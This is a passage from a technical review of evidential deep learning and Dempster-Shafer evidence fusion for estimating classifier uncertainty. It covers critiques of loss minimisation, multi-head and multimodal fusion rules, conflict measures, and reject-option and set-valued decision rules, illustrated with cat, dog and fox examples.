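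The remedy also means that the outputs can no longer be read as a mass function. An α of 0.1 means evidence of −0.9, so α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives a belief of −3 in each class and a vacuity of 10. Vacuity is no longer a share of belief, though it is still highest for these inputs.

### Can a network learn its own ignorance from labels?

These failures all stem from the training objective. Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the true class probabilities, and thus about the gap between them and the network's estimate. A label gives information about the class probabilities but none about how uncertain the network's estimate of them is. Bengs and colleagues add that most methods have settings that directly control the reported uncertainty, which makes its amount largely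 arbitrary. The penalty weight λ is such a setting. Changing it from 0.1 to 1 raised the best vacuity for the same ambiguous photographs from 0.40 to 0.86.

Jürgens and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare the learned distribution with a reference distribution. If one could draw many training sets of the same size and train a classifier on each, the spread of their predictions for one input would show how uncertain the class probabilities really are. An honest Dirichlet distribution should have the same spread. They prove three results, which Shen and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*

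An "inner" loss scores only the average class probabilities, so the distribution that minimises it is not unique. One such loss, which Sensoy and colleagues considered and Aguilar and colleagues used, is ln S − ln α for the labelled class. It equals ln 3 both when the α values are (1, 1, 1), which means no evidence, and when they are (50, 50, 50), which means plentiful, evenly split evidence. Only the penalty makes training favour one over the other.

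An "outer" loss, such as Sensoy and colleagues' squared error, averages the loss over the whole distribution of class probabilities. Without a penalty, this average is lowest when the distribution is a single point, so the network should report complete certainty about the class probabilities. The first row of the table for ambiguous photographs shows this case. If the average probabilities stay the same, more evidence reduces the spread term, whether the training data contain ten such photographs or ten thousand.

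Jürgens and colleagues prove that when a penalty is added, for any process generating the data, there is some λ above 0 for which the best distribution differs from the reference. They do not prove that every λ fails, but choosing one that works would require knowing the reference distribution, which the method is supposed to estimate. The penalty also keeps the vacuity of the ambiguous photographs at 0.86 however many the network sees, although ignorance about their class probabilities should shrink as examples accumulate.

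Supporters of evidential deep learning can reply that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a good ranking. Halving or squaring every vacuity leaves AUROC unchanged, so a score can rank unfamiliar inputs highest even if its values are useless as amounts of ignorance. Shen and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that evidential networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, similar to the energy score that Xie used for comparison, and succeed at such tasks despite estimating uncertainty poorly. They also find that adding uncertainty about the network's own parameters improves the estimates but takes more computation.

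The reply is persuasive for networks that learned from varied outliers or from distances, where vacuity ranked unfamiliar inputs well. It is much weaker for the plain method, which often ranked them worse than softmax did. Even a good ranking does not justify giving vacuity values a fixed meaning, such as reading 0.5 as half ignorant. The objection also still matters for ranking when many familiar inputs are ambiguous, because the penalty can raise their vacuity to the level of unfamiliar ones.

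### Newer variants

Recent variants change the form of the distribution or the penalty. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) replace the Dirichlet distribution, which they consider too restrictive for complex or unexpected inputs, with a more general one. They report better uncertainty estimates, including when some classes are rare or the training images are noisy. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that the evidential loss tends to produce overly concentrated distributions in fine-tuned language models, as the theory predicts for a weak penalty. They add a term that limits how much irrelevant information the evidence can contain. Both methods still learn from class labels, which don't directly indicate how uncertain the network should be.

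Other researchers look for ways to check the estimates. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) treats the problem as one of "epistemic calibration" for classifiers that output a distribution over class probabilities. Ordinary calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the predictions are right. It is harder to check a distribution over class probabilities in a comparable way, because no dataset records the true class probabilities of its inputs.

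### Random-set networks

Evidential networks put mass only on single classes and on the whole frame. If a photograph shows only a collar, such a network must split the evidence between cat and dog or withhold it. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues removed this restriction in *Random-Set Neural Networks* (ICLR 2025). Their network outputs degrees of belief for sets of classes as well as single classes, so it can put mass on {cat, dog}.

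The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of classes, from 1,023 non-empty sets for ten classes to more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Manchingal and colleagues therefore select a limited number of sets in advance, favouring sets of classes that overlap in the network's features. During training, the target belief for a set is 1 if it contains the labelled class and 0 if it does not. Two extra terms in the loss discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than 1. Betting probabilities give the predicted class, and the uncertainty score is the size of the range of probability distributions compatible with the beliefs. This range shrinks to a single distribution when all the mass is on single classes.

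They tested three networks on unfamiliar images, using house numbers and photographs of natural and urban scenes for a CIFAR-10 network, clothing and Japanese characters for a handwritten-digit network, and ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, for an ImageNet network. The random-set network detected unfamiliar images better than the Bayesian and ensemble methods in the comparison, and was also more accurate on the known classes. These tests compared only familiar with unfamiliar images, so they don't show whether ambiguous images would also receive a wide range.

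The range should be narrow for ambiguous images that resemble the training data, but the reason for this also leaves the network open to the loss-minimisation objection. Suppose the photographs are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The outputs that best fit the targets are a belief of 0.5 in cat, 0.5 in dog and 1 in "cat or dog". The mass on {cat, dog} is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the beliefs are ordinary probabilities. The same holds for every input whose label frequencies the network learns exactly, so mass can appear on sets of several classes only where the network fits the targets imperfectly. The amount of that mass therefore depends on the training procedure and the choice of sets, as well as on how little the network has learned about the input.

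## Fusing several predictors and reading their disagreement

An evidential network has to learn to estimate its own ignorance from labels that contain no information about it. Disagreement among several predictions provides another signal. The predictions may come from several output heads on one network, altered copies of one input, separately trained networks, or sensors that record different things.

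Conflict between them has a built-in limit as a warning. Mass on Θ contradicts nothing, so two sources can conflict only with the mass they have committed to narrower sets:

κ ≤ (1 − m₁(Θ)) × (1 − m₂(Θ)).

If two sources each assign mass 0.9 to Θ, their conflict κ is at most 0.01. An unfamiliar input therefore produces high conflict only when the predictors are confident about it.

### Three heads on one encoder

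Sulc attached three output heads to one encoder, the part of a network that turns a photograph into features. Each head computes evidence for every class, as in evidential deep learning, and converts it into masses on single classes and Θ. Yager's rule combines the first two heads and then adds the third. A small extra network estimates how reliable the second and third heads are, and discounting weakens them accordingly. The main term of the loss is −ln m(A), where m(A) is the combined mass on the labelled class A. A smaller term penalises mass on Θ.

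Sulc also trained a version with Dempster's rule, to test whether Yager's is better suited to training. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the result changes when one number changes slightly. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, so it magnifies small changes when κ is near 1. In the conflict case, adding a small amount ε to source 1's mass on dog raises the conjunctive mass on dog by ε. Yager's output rises by the same amount, but Dempster's rule divides by 0.19, so its output rises by 5.3ε.

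Sulc found that the largest gradient of Dempster's rule for two opposed sources is 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the conflict between them. This is 1.33 at κ = 0.25 and about 5,000 at κ = 0.9998. The largest gradient of Yager's rule is 1 at every level of conflict, and Sulc proves that it can never exceed 1 because the rule only multiplies masses and adds the products. On 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average κ of 0.75, Dempster's gradients were about seven times as large as Yager's.

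This bound covers the combination step but not the whole loss, because a logarithm is steep near zero. Removing the division therefore does not, by itself, make the gradients smaller. Suppose the correct answer in the conflict case is dog, and training moves a little of source 1's mass from cat to dog. The main term of the loss then falls at a rate of 11.1 under Yager's rule and 6.4 under Dempster's, because Yager's rule leaves only 0.09 on dog, where the logarithm is steeper.

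The practical difference was also small. The Dempster network classified 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the Yager network 94.33%. To keep training with Dempster's rule stable, Sulc clamped 1 − κ so that it could not fall below 0.00000001. Sulc argues that Dempster's rule works only because this clamp removes the high-conflict cases. But the average κ on the test images was 0.022, so few of them can have come near the clamp, though conflict may have been higher early in training.

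### What the combined ignorance responded to

Sulc used the mass on Θ to separate CIFAR-10 images from seven kinds of unfamiliar input: CIFAR-100 images, house numbers, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and two kinds of random noise. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven, with its standard deviation over five training runs.

| Method | Average AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
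| Ensemble of five networks | 0.954 | 0.002 |
| Three heads, Dempster's rule with the clamp | 0.912 | 0.012 |
| Plain evidential deep learning | 0.895 | 0.031 |
| Energy score on the Yager network | 0.863 | 0.056 |
| Three heads, Yager's rule | 0.860 | 0.055 |

Yager's rule did no better than an energy score taken from the same network, and worse on average than an evidential network with a single head. Its results also varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to rank it among the single networks. The ensemble's lead is much clearer, but it requires training and running five networks. Sulc's three heads took only 14% longer to run than the energy score.

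The mass that Yager's rule puts on Θ, its measure of ignorance, also rose on familiar images that people found hard. Fifty people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and Sulc compared the mass on Θ with how much they disagreed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.278 for Yager's rule and 0.263 for Dempster's. Yager's score separated the most contested tenth of the images from the least contested tenth with an AUROC of 0.77. The rules differed mainly in scale. On the most contested tenth, the mass on Θ averaged 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's.

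The pattern also held for language. Sulc used 1,514 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ignorance under Yager's rule had a rank correlation of 0.346 with how much the people disagreed, compared with 0.390 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax network. Ignorance was 0.076 on the quarter of pairs that people disagreed on most and 0.036 on the quarter they disagreed on least.

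This is a defect for telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because the same number rises for both. Sulc presents it as a success, since the network was unsure about the same images people were unsure about. To distinguish the two kinds of input, the system should report κ and the product of the heads' masses on Θ separately, whereas Sulc scored only their sum. Dempster's version may have done better at finding unfamiliar images partly because it never moves the conflict over familiar but ambiguous images into ignorance.

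Even κ alone does not show that the heads disagreed. Sulc explains the higher ignorance by saying that an ambiguous image "drives the heads apart". But three identical heads that each put 0.955 on one class and 0.045 on another would also give a Yager ignorance of 0.043, almost the figure for the most contested images. Measuring the distance between the heads' masses would show whether they disagreed.

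The learned reliability weights did not help. Sulc added heavy noise to the features entering the second head. In each of three training runs, the extra network gave that head the lowest reliability, but the values were 0.99995 to 0.99998, so discounting changed almost nothing. Sulc suspects that heads using the same features disagree too little for the network to learn which are reliable.

The order in which Yager's rule combined the heads also mattered little. On CIFAR-10, changing the order shifted the combined masses by 0.002 in total and did not change any image's predicted class. On CIFAR-100, where the average κ was 0.144, the shift was 0.012.

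### Four experts on ImageNet

Dempster's rule can also run inside a classifier with a thousand classes. In *An Evidential Deep Network Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory for Large Dataset*, Deregnaucourt, Lechervy and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNeXt-50, an image network, with several "experts". Each expert receives the same features and outputs a mass for every class and one for Θ.

The full list of subsets of a thousand classes is far too long to store. When all the mass is on single classes and Θ, however, Dempster's rule for any number of sources reduces to one short calculation per class:

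m(class j) is proportional to [the product over sources of (mᵢ(j) + mᵢ(Θ))] − [the product over sources of mᵢ(Θ)].

In the conflict case, this gives cat a mass of (0.9 + 0.1) × (0 + 0.1) − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09 before rescaling, which matches the earlier result. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, and the computer can process all the classes at once.

In a single training run of each, the network with four experts classified 77.65% of ImageNet images correctly, and the standard version 77.77%. To test unfamiliar inputs, Deregnaucourt and colleagues showed house numbers to networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and counted how often each network assigned an image to the whole frame. The evidential networks did so much more often than the standard ones, and both kinds rarely did so for familiar images.

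House numbers are a far OOD input for these networks. The count also does not separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, a weakness it shares with Tong and colleagues' rejection rate.

Changing the number of experts on CIFAR-100 made little difference. Deregnaucourt and colleagues attribute this to the experts not being guaranteed to be independent, and suggest using separate networks instead. Training probably contributes too, because the loss depends only on the combined masses, so training can compensate for experts that repeat one another. For example, four identical experts that each put 0.44 on cat give a combined mass of 0.9, the same as one expert with 0.9. A single expert's masses therefore have no fixed meaning, because they depend on the number of experts.

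### Comparing altered copies of one input

A single trained network can also supply several sources if it sees several versions of the input. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) introduces a method that does this without retraining, called conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL). C-EDL makes several copies of an image, each altered in a way that leaves the correct label unchanged, and the network computes Dirichlet parameters α for each copy. C-EDL then measures two kinds of conflict.

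C_intra measures how much the support for each class varies between copies. For each class, it divides the standard deviation of α across the copies by the mean, and it averages the result over the classes. C_inter measures how evenly each copy supports competing classes. For every pair of classes in a copy it computes

(smaller α / larger α) × (2 × smaller α / S),

where S is the sum of that copy's α values. It squares these numbers, adds them up to get x, and takes 1 − exp(−βx), averaged over the copies. The total is

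C = C_inter + C_intra − C_inter × C_intra − λ(C_inter − C_intra)².

Finally, the method averages the α values over the copies and multiplies the averages by exp(−δC). This keeps the predicted class but lowers the total evidence, so vacuity rises with conflict. The designer chooses β, λ and δ.

The next table applies the formulas to two copies of an image on the frame {cat, dog, fox}, with β = δ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

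| α for copy 1 | α for copy 2 | C_intra | C_inter | C | Vacuity before | Vacuity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 1, 1) | (28, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (28, 1, 1) | (1, 28, 1) | 0.62 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (28, 28, 1) | (28, 28, 1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.59 |

C is nearly the same in the last three rows, even though the copies contradict each other in the first of these rows, agree that the image is ambiguous in the second, and have no evidence in the third. C_inter is high without evidence because it compares α values. A class with no evidence has α = 1, so three such classes look evenly supported. C therefore measures doubt in general, and only C_intra shows when the copies contradict each other.

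As with Nandy and colleagues' remedy, the adjusted numbers no longer form a mass function. In the last row, vacuity exceeds 1 and each class has a belief of −0.20.

Barker and colleagues also claim that C always lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as either kind of conflict grows, provided λ is at most 0.5. Their proof assumes that a standard deviation can't exceed its mean, which fails with more than two copies. Suppose five copies each give α = 100 to a different one of five classes and 1 to the others. C_intra is then 1.90, and with λ = 0.5, C is only 0.09, which indicates near agreement in this extreme case of complete disagreement.

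### What the altered copies added

Barker and colleagues set a threshold on uncertainty and measured coverage, the share of inputs that the system still answers. Coverage should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The table gives coverage in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for networks trained on handwritten digits. "Copies averaged" is the method without the conflict adjustment.

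| Unfamiliar images | Inputs | Plain evidential | Copies averaged | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Unfamiliar | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clothing | Familiar | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Japanese characters | Unfamiliar | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Japanese characters | Familiar | 95.4 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Letters and digits | Unfamiliar | 10.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Letters and digits | Familiar | 92.7 | 90.7 | 89.9 |

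Averaging over the copies brought most of the improvement. The conflict step clearly lowered the coverage of unfamiliar images only for the Japanese characters, and it lowered the coverage of familiar images somewhat each time. Part of the gain over the plain network comes from answering fewer inputs of every kind. AUROC avoids that problem. In slides for *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning*, the 2026 conference version, Barker and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.998 for digits against clothing, up from 0.984.

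The largest gains were on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. For the clothing pair, coverage of attacked images fell from 52.2% to 16.4% with averaging and to 15.5% with the conflict step. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, coverage fell from 20.0% to 1.25% with the full method. An attack tuned to exact pixel values often fails when those values change, so altered copies are a natural defence.

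The conflict step mattered more when the copies came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network instead of altering the image. Averaging dropout copies raised the coverage of clothing images to 7.6%, worse than the plain network, and the conflict step lowered it to 1.8%.

Barker and colleagues call the extra running time negligible, but each copy needs its own pass through the network, so five copies need about five times the computation. Running time may rise by less if a graphics processor runs the copies together. The extra computation removes part of evidential deep learning's main advantage over ensembles, although the user still trains and stores only one network.

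### Using conflict to score unfamiliar inputs

Few methods use a conflict measure directly as the score for unfamiliar inputs. *Quantum Conflict Measurement in Decision Making for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes close, but it uses conflict at an earlier stage. It represents each mass as a complex number whose squared magnitude is the mass and whose angle can carry extra information about the source. The method is called "quantum" because quantum theory uses such numbers. Its Quantum Conflict Indicator is 1 minus the fourth power of the similarity between two sources, where similarity also counts partly overlapping sets.

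With all angles at zero, the indicator is 0.996 for the conflict case and 0 for the ignorance case. However, it is 0.89 for a source that assigns 0.9 to cat paired with a vacuous source, even though the two don't contradict each other. Jousselme's distance has the same fault.

To detect unfamiliar images, Dong and colleagues build a description of each known class from the features of its images. They treat each image as a source of evidence and discount the images that conflict with the rest before combining them all. They use conflict here to keep untypical images from distorting the descriptions. When a new image arrives, the network predicts its class, and the score measures how badly the image fits that class's description, so the score is closer to a distance than to a measure of conflict.

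The method was trained on a subset of ImageNet and tested on five sets of unfamiliar images, including species photographs, textures and scenes. Its average AUROC was 1.2% higher than that of the best competing method. The winning version also used a score based on the network's raw outputs, so the gain can't be attributed to the conflict indicator alone.

Huang and colleagues used conflict itself as a score with vision-language models, but ignorance did better on average on their OOD images. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) instead uses conflict in the model's features as a sign that the model has described something that is not in the picture. Conflict can rank unfamiliar inputs well, but the evidence so far favours ignorance for this.

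### Sources that see different things

Conflict is more informative when the sources receive different data. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, used separate pre-trained encoders for speech, video, text and bodily signals, and combined them by Dempster's rule. A sarcastic remark may have cheerful words and an angry tone, and averaging would hide the contradiction. They kept κ as a score to choose which predictions a person should check. The 20% of samples with the highest κ contained 80% of the errors, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%. They also trained the network directly on the conflict signal, so their κ partly reflects what the network learned about difficult cases.

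Giving each predictor different data does not guarantee a useful κ. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) tested fusion rules on samples with deliberately mismatched views. On one set of scene photographs, conflict stayed low even after the mismatch because every view was already uncertain, and sources that commit little mass can't conflict much.

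*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a drone detector with two data streams, in which the conflict term never became active. The system treats a stream that detects nothing as vacuous, so that a temporarily blind sensor can't overrule one that sees the drone. This also prevents conflict when only one stream detects something, which happened in 16–21% of frames. When both detected something, they usually agreed, because a drone was visible in about 94–99% of frames. The paper suggests counting weak detections as evidence for "background", which would let the streams conflict but would also give a blind sensor some power to overrule a good one.

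A designer can also create different views by dividing the input. In *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2026) cut images of handwritten digits into quarters and trained a separate classifier on each, using simulated quantum circuits. They combined the classifiers' masses with the disjunctive rule, which needs only one source to be reliable. The combination was more accurate than any of the four classifiers alone. Quarters of a digit are more distinct than four heads reading the same features, but they still come from one image, so a badly written 4 affects several of them. Kempkes and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar images only on single classifiers that saw the whole image, which reached AUROCs of up to 0.83.

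### When disagreement means unfamiliar and when it means ambiguous

Disagreement between separately trained networks is mainly a sign of unfamiliarity. Suppose the training data contain many photographs of animals that could be a cat or a dog, half with each label. Networks that learn these frequencies well will all predict an even split, so the distance between the networks is near 0 and the conflict within each one is high. For a photograph of a lawnmower, the training data do not determine the answer, so networks with different random starting points may predict different animals. The distance between them is then high and the internal conflict is near 0. κ can be high in both cases.

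This reasoning can fail in either direction. Networks sometimes memorise the labels of ambiguous training photographs, and may then give confident, opposite answers for similar new ones. They can also agree on unfamiliar inputs. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, five networks with different random starting points may all learn to associate grass with dogs, and then classify a lawnmower on grass as a dog.

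Sharing an encoder makes false agreement more likely. If the encoder gives a wolf the features of a dog, every head receives those dog features, and no combination of heads can recover the difference. Sulc's results are consistent with this, since the five-network ensemble found unfamiliar images better than either version with three heads. But the ensemble also had about five times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate encoders.

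When the sources observe different things, disagreement more often reflects the input itself or a faulty sensor. For example, cheerful words contradict an angry tone even if the system was trained on thousands of sarcastic remarks. The table gives the most likely explanation of disagreement for each arrangement of sources.

| Arrangement | What the sources share | Likeliest meaning of strong disagreement |
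|---|---|---|
| Heads on one encoder | Input, features and training data | Hard to interpret, because heads reading the same features differ little |
| Altered copies, one network | The whole network | The answer depends on details that should not matter, as with an attacked or unfamiliar image |
| Separately trained networks | Input and training data | The training data did not settle the answer, so the input may be unfamiliar |
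| Different sensors or parts of the input | The scene and usually the labels | The content is mixed, or one source is faulty |

Networks that learned from the same data are not distinct sources, so averaging their masses is safer than multiplying them. The distance between their masses can then serve as a separate measure of disagreement.

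## Deciding what to do with a flagged input

Once a system has its masses, from one network or several, it can name one animal, name several, ask for another photograph or pass the input to a person.

### Picking one answer

The simplest criteria are to pick the answer with the highest belief, the highest plausibility or the highest betting probability (also known as pignistic probability), which shares each mass equally among the answers in its set. If a classifier puts mass only on single answers and Θ, all three criteria pick the same animal. They can disagree when some of the mass is on pairs. Suppose the masses are 0.3 on cat, 0.1 on dog, 0.5 on {dog, fox} and 0.1 on Θ:

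| Criterion | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plausibility | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Betting probability | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Belief favours cat, while the other two favour dog. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) relates the criteria to attitudes towards mass that the evidence assigns to a set of classes without dividing it among them. Belief assumes the worst case within each set, and plausibility assumes the best. The Hurwicz criterion mixes the two, using a "pessimism index" between 0 and 1 as the weight on the worst case. Strat (2013) points out in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* that no theory can recommend an action on insufficient information without an added assumption.

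Smets defended betting probability by arguing that anyone who bets using numbers that are not probabilities can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose. Betting probability, like the indifference principle, depends on how finely the frame divides the answers. If a source on the frame {cat, dog} puts 0.2 on cat and 0.8 on Θ, splitting "dog" into three breeds lowers the betting probability of cat from 0.6 to 0.4, while the belief in cat stays at 0.2 and its plausibility at 1.

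Betting probabilities, like any single distribution over the classes, also hide the amount of evidence. After Dempster's rule, they are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for cat, dog and fox in the conflict case, and 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27 in the ignorance case. Plentiful evidence that supported the three animals in the ignorance case's proportions would give the same probabilities. The amount of evidence doesn't matter if the system must name one animal, but it does if the system can decline to answer.

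### Two reasons to abstain

The classic approach, which dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970, is to reject an input when its highest class probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but rejects more inputs. A threshold of 0.6 rejects both running cases, but the rejection doesn't indicate what to do next.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the classifier cannot recover the right relation between inputs and classes. This can happen because the classes overlap, when the features lack the information that would separate them, or because the model is too simple, for example when it draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve divides. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A test that better separates the classes, such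 as a photograph from another angle, helps with overlap, and a more flexible model helps with poor fit. If neither is available, "cat or dog" may still be a useful answer.

Distance rejection, also called novelty rejection, applies when an input is far from all the training examples. If the photograph shows a lawnmower, neither a second photograph nor a list of possible animals will help, so a person should examine the input. The lasting fix depends on the cause they find. Hendrickx and colleagues list gaps in the training set, deliberate attacks, broken sensors and gradual change in the data among the causes. New training data helps with gaps and gradual change, but a broken sensor needs repair.

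The distance check and the ambiguity check can be separate components. The distance check only compares the input with the training data, so it can run as a filter before the classifier. The ambiguity check needs the classifier's output. When there are several classifiers, *Reject Strategies Driven Combination of Pattern Classifiers* uses evidence theory to combine them before rejecting an input for distance or ambiguity.

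### Answering with a set

A system that may answer with a set needs a value for vague but correct answers. In the method of Ma and Denœux, in *Partial classification in the belief function framework*, which Tong and colleagues built into their prototype networks, the user chooses a tolerance for imprecision. At 0.5, a correct pair is worth no more than a random pick from it, and at 1, any set that contains the truth is worth as much as the exact answer. A tolerance of 0.8 gives these utilities:

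| Answer | If it is a cat | If it is a dog | If it is a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cat or dog" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Cat, dog or fox" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The expected utility of an answer is the sum, over all sets with mass, of the set's mass times the answer's utility in the worst or best case within that set. In the conflict case, the masses on cat and dog contribute 0.8 × (0.474 + 0.474) = 0.76 to the expected utility of "cat or dog". The 0.053 on Θ adds nothing in the worst case, where the animal is a fox, and 0.04 in the best.

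| Answer | Conflict, worst case | Conflict, best case | Ignorance, worst case | Ignorance, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| "Cat or dog" | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| "Cat, dog or fox" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the conflict case, "cat or dog" is the best answer whatever the user's attitude. In the ignorance case, a pessimist answers "cat, dog or fox", but "cat" is the best answer whenever the pessimism index is below about 0.28, even though there is almost no evidence for it. An optimistic setting is therefore dangerous for unfamiliar inputs.

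Tong and colleagues avoided comparing all 1,023 sets that ten classes can form by keeping only sets of classes that the network tends to confuse, such as {cat, dog} and {deer, horse}. On CIFAR-10 at a tolerance of 0.8, the network assigned a set to 13% of test images, compared with 14% when it could use every set.

"Cat, dog or fox" is a poor answer for the lawnmower, because the 0.68 is based on the assumption that one of the three is right, but it is the best answer for a familiar photograph with a third of the mass on each animal. Denœux's (2023) software guide, *Introduction to the evclass package*, adds an "unknown class" to both the possible truths and the possible answers. In its example, the loss is 1 for a wrong class, 0.2 for declining, and 0.22 for answering "unknown" when the input belongs to a known class. Answering "unknown" has no loss when the input belongs to none of the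 known classes.

With these costs, if the mass on Θ is shared equally among cat, dog, fox and "unknown", declining has the lowest expected cost in the conflict case (0.20, against 0.217 for "unknown"), and "unknown" has the lowest in the ignorance case (0.175). But the result depends on the number of classes. "Unknown" beats declining only when its betting probability exceeds 1/11, which requires a mass above 0.36 on Θ with three known classes. With ten, the mass would have to exceed 1, so the system could never answer "unknown". Taking the best case within each set avoids this problem, because the required mass is then 0.09 for any number of classes.

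*Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one belief threshold to decide both when to predict a set of classes and when to reject an input. The network gives each class a separate plausibility. The mass on a set is the product of the plausibilities of the classes in it and one minus the plausibility of each class outside it. Suppose the plausibilities are 0.9 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The mass on {cat, dog} is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77, and the mass on each of cat and dog alone is 0.09. With a threshold of 0.8, no single animal has enough belief, but "cat or dog" does, with 0.94. If all three plausibilities are 0.05, then 0.95³ = 0.86 of the mass is on the empty set, which here represents ignorance. No set of animals reaches the threshold, so the system rejects the input.

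### Answer sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction, unlike expected utility, guarantees how often the answer sets contain the true class. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Suppose there are 99 and the user accepts a 10% error rate. The system scores each example by how badly its true class fits, for instance by 1 minus that class's plausibility, and takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new photograph, the answer set contains every class whose score is at or below the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.6 includes every animal with a plausibility of at least 0.4, which gives {cat, dog} in the conflict case and all three animals in the ignorance case.

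The sets then contain the true class at least 90% of the time, however poor the masses are, though poor masses make the sets larger. *Reliable Classifications with Guaranteed Confidence Using the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Kempkes, Dunjko and colleagues, 2024) combines conformal prediction with a network trained to output a generalised probability measure. At the same error bound, the resulting sets were smaller than those from a calibrated softmax classifier, especially for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for classifiers that can decline to answer.

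The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Fan and colleagues note that this confines the method to settings without unknown classes. A new camera can also push the error rate above 10%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of input separately. If one photograph in ten is ambiguous, the sets could be wrong on all of the ambiguous ones and still meet the 90% target.

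A system should therefore check for ignorance before it builds an answer set. It should apply the same check to the calibration examples, because otherwise the inputs that pass would differ from the examples used to set the cut-off.

### A rule with two thresholds

For two sources, the system can compare two numbers with thresholds: κ before rescaling, and the product of the sources' masses on Θ. With both thresholds at 0.2, the rule is:

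| | κ below 0.2 | κ at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignorance below 0.2** | Give the best single answer | Run a more discriminating test, or answer with a set |
| **Ignorance at least 0.2** | Send to a person | Send to a person, with the competing answers |

The conflict case (κ = 0.81, ignorance = 0.01) should get a test, and the ignorance case (κ = 0.005, ignorance = 0.81) should go to a person. Both numbers can also be high. For example, if one source puts 0.5 on cat, the other puts 0.5 on dog, and each leaves 0.5 on Θ, then κ and ignorance are both 0.25. The photograph might show a badly lit cat, or a wolf that slightly resembles both animals. It should be treated as a case of ignorance, because "cat or dog" is a safe answer only if the animal is on the list.

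For two sources, √κ + √ignorance cannot exceed 1, so κ and ignorance can't both be above 0.25. If both thresholds are higher than that, the rule will never detect the mixed case. The thresholds also need resetting when the number of sources changes.

### What each action costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a second photograph costs 1 and a human review costs 3, and the reviewer is always right. If the animal is a cat or a dog, a second photograph in the conflict case shows which one nine times out of ten. In the ignorance case it adds nothing. Using betting probabilities, the expected costs are:

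| Action | Conflict case | Ignorance case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "cat" now | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Take a second photograph | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Ask a person | 3 | 3 |

In the conflict case, for example, taking a second photograph has an expected loss of 1 for the photograph plus 10 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2 for the remaining errors. The estimates for the ignorance case are much less certain. Belief and plausibility put the expected loss of answering "cat" now between 4.7 and 5.3 in the conflict case, but between 0.9 and 9.1 in the ignorance case. If the photograph shows a lawnmower, answering "cat" has a loss of 10.

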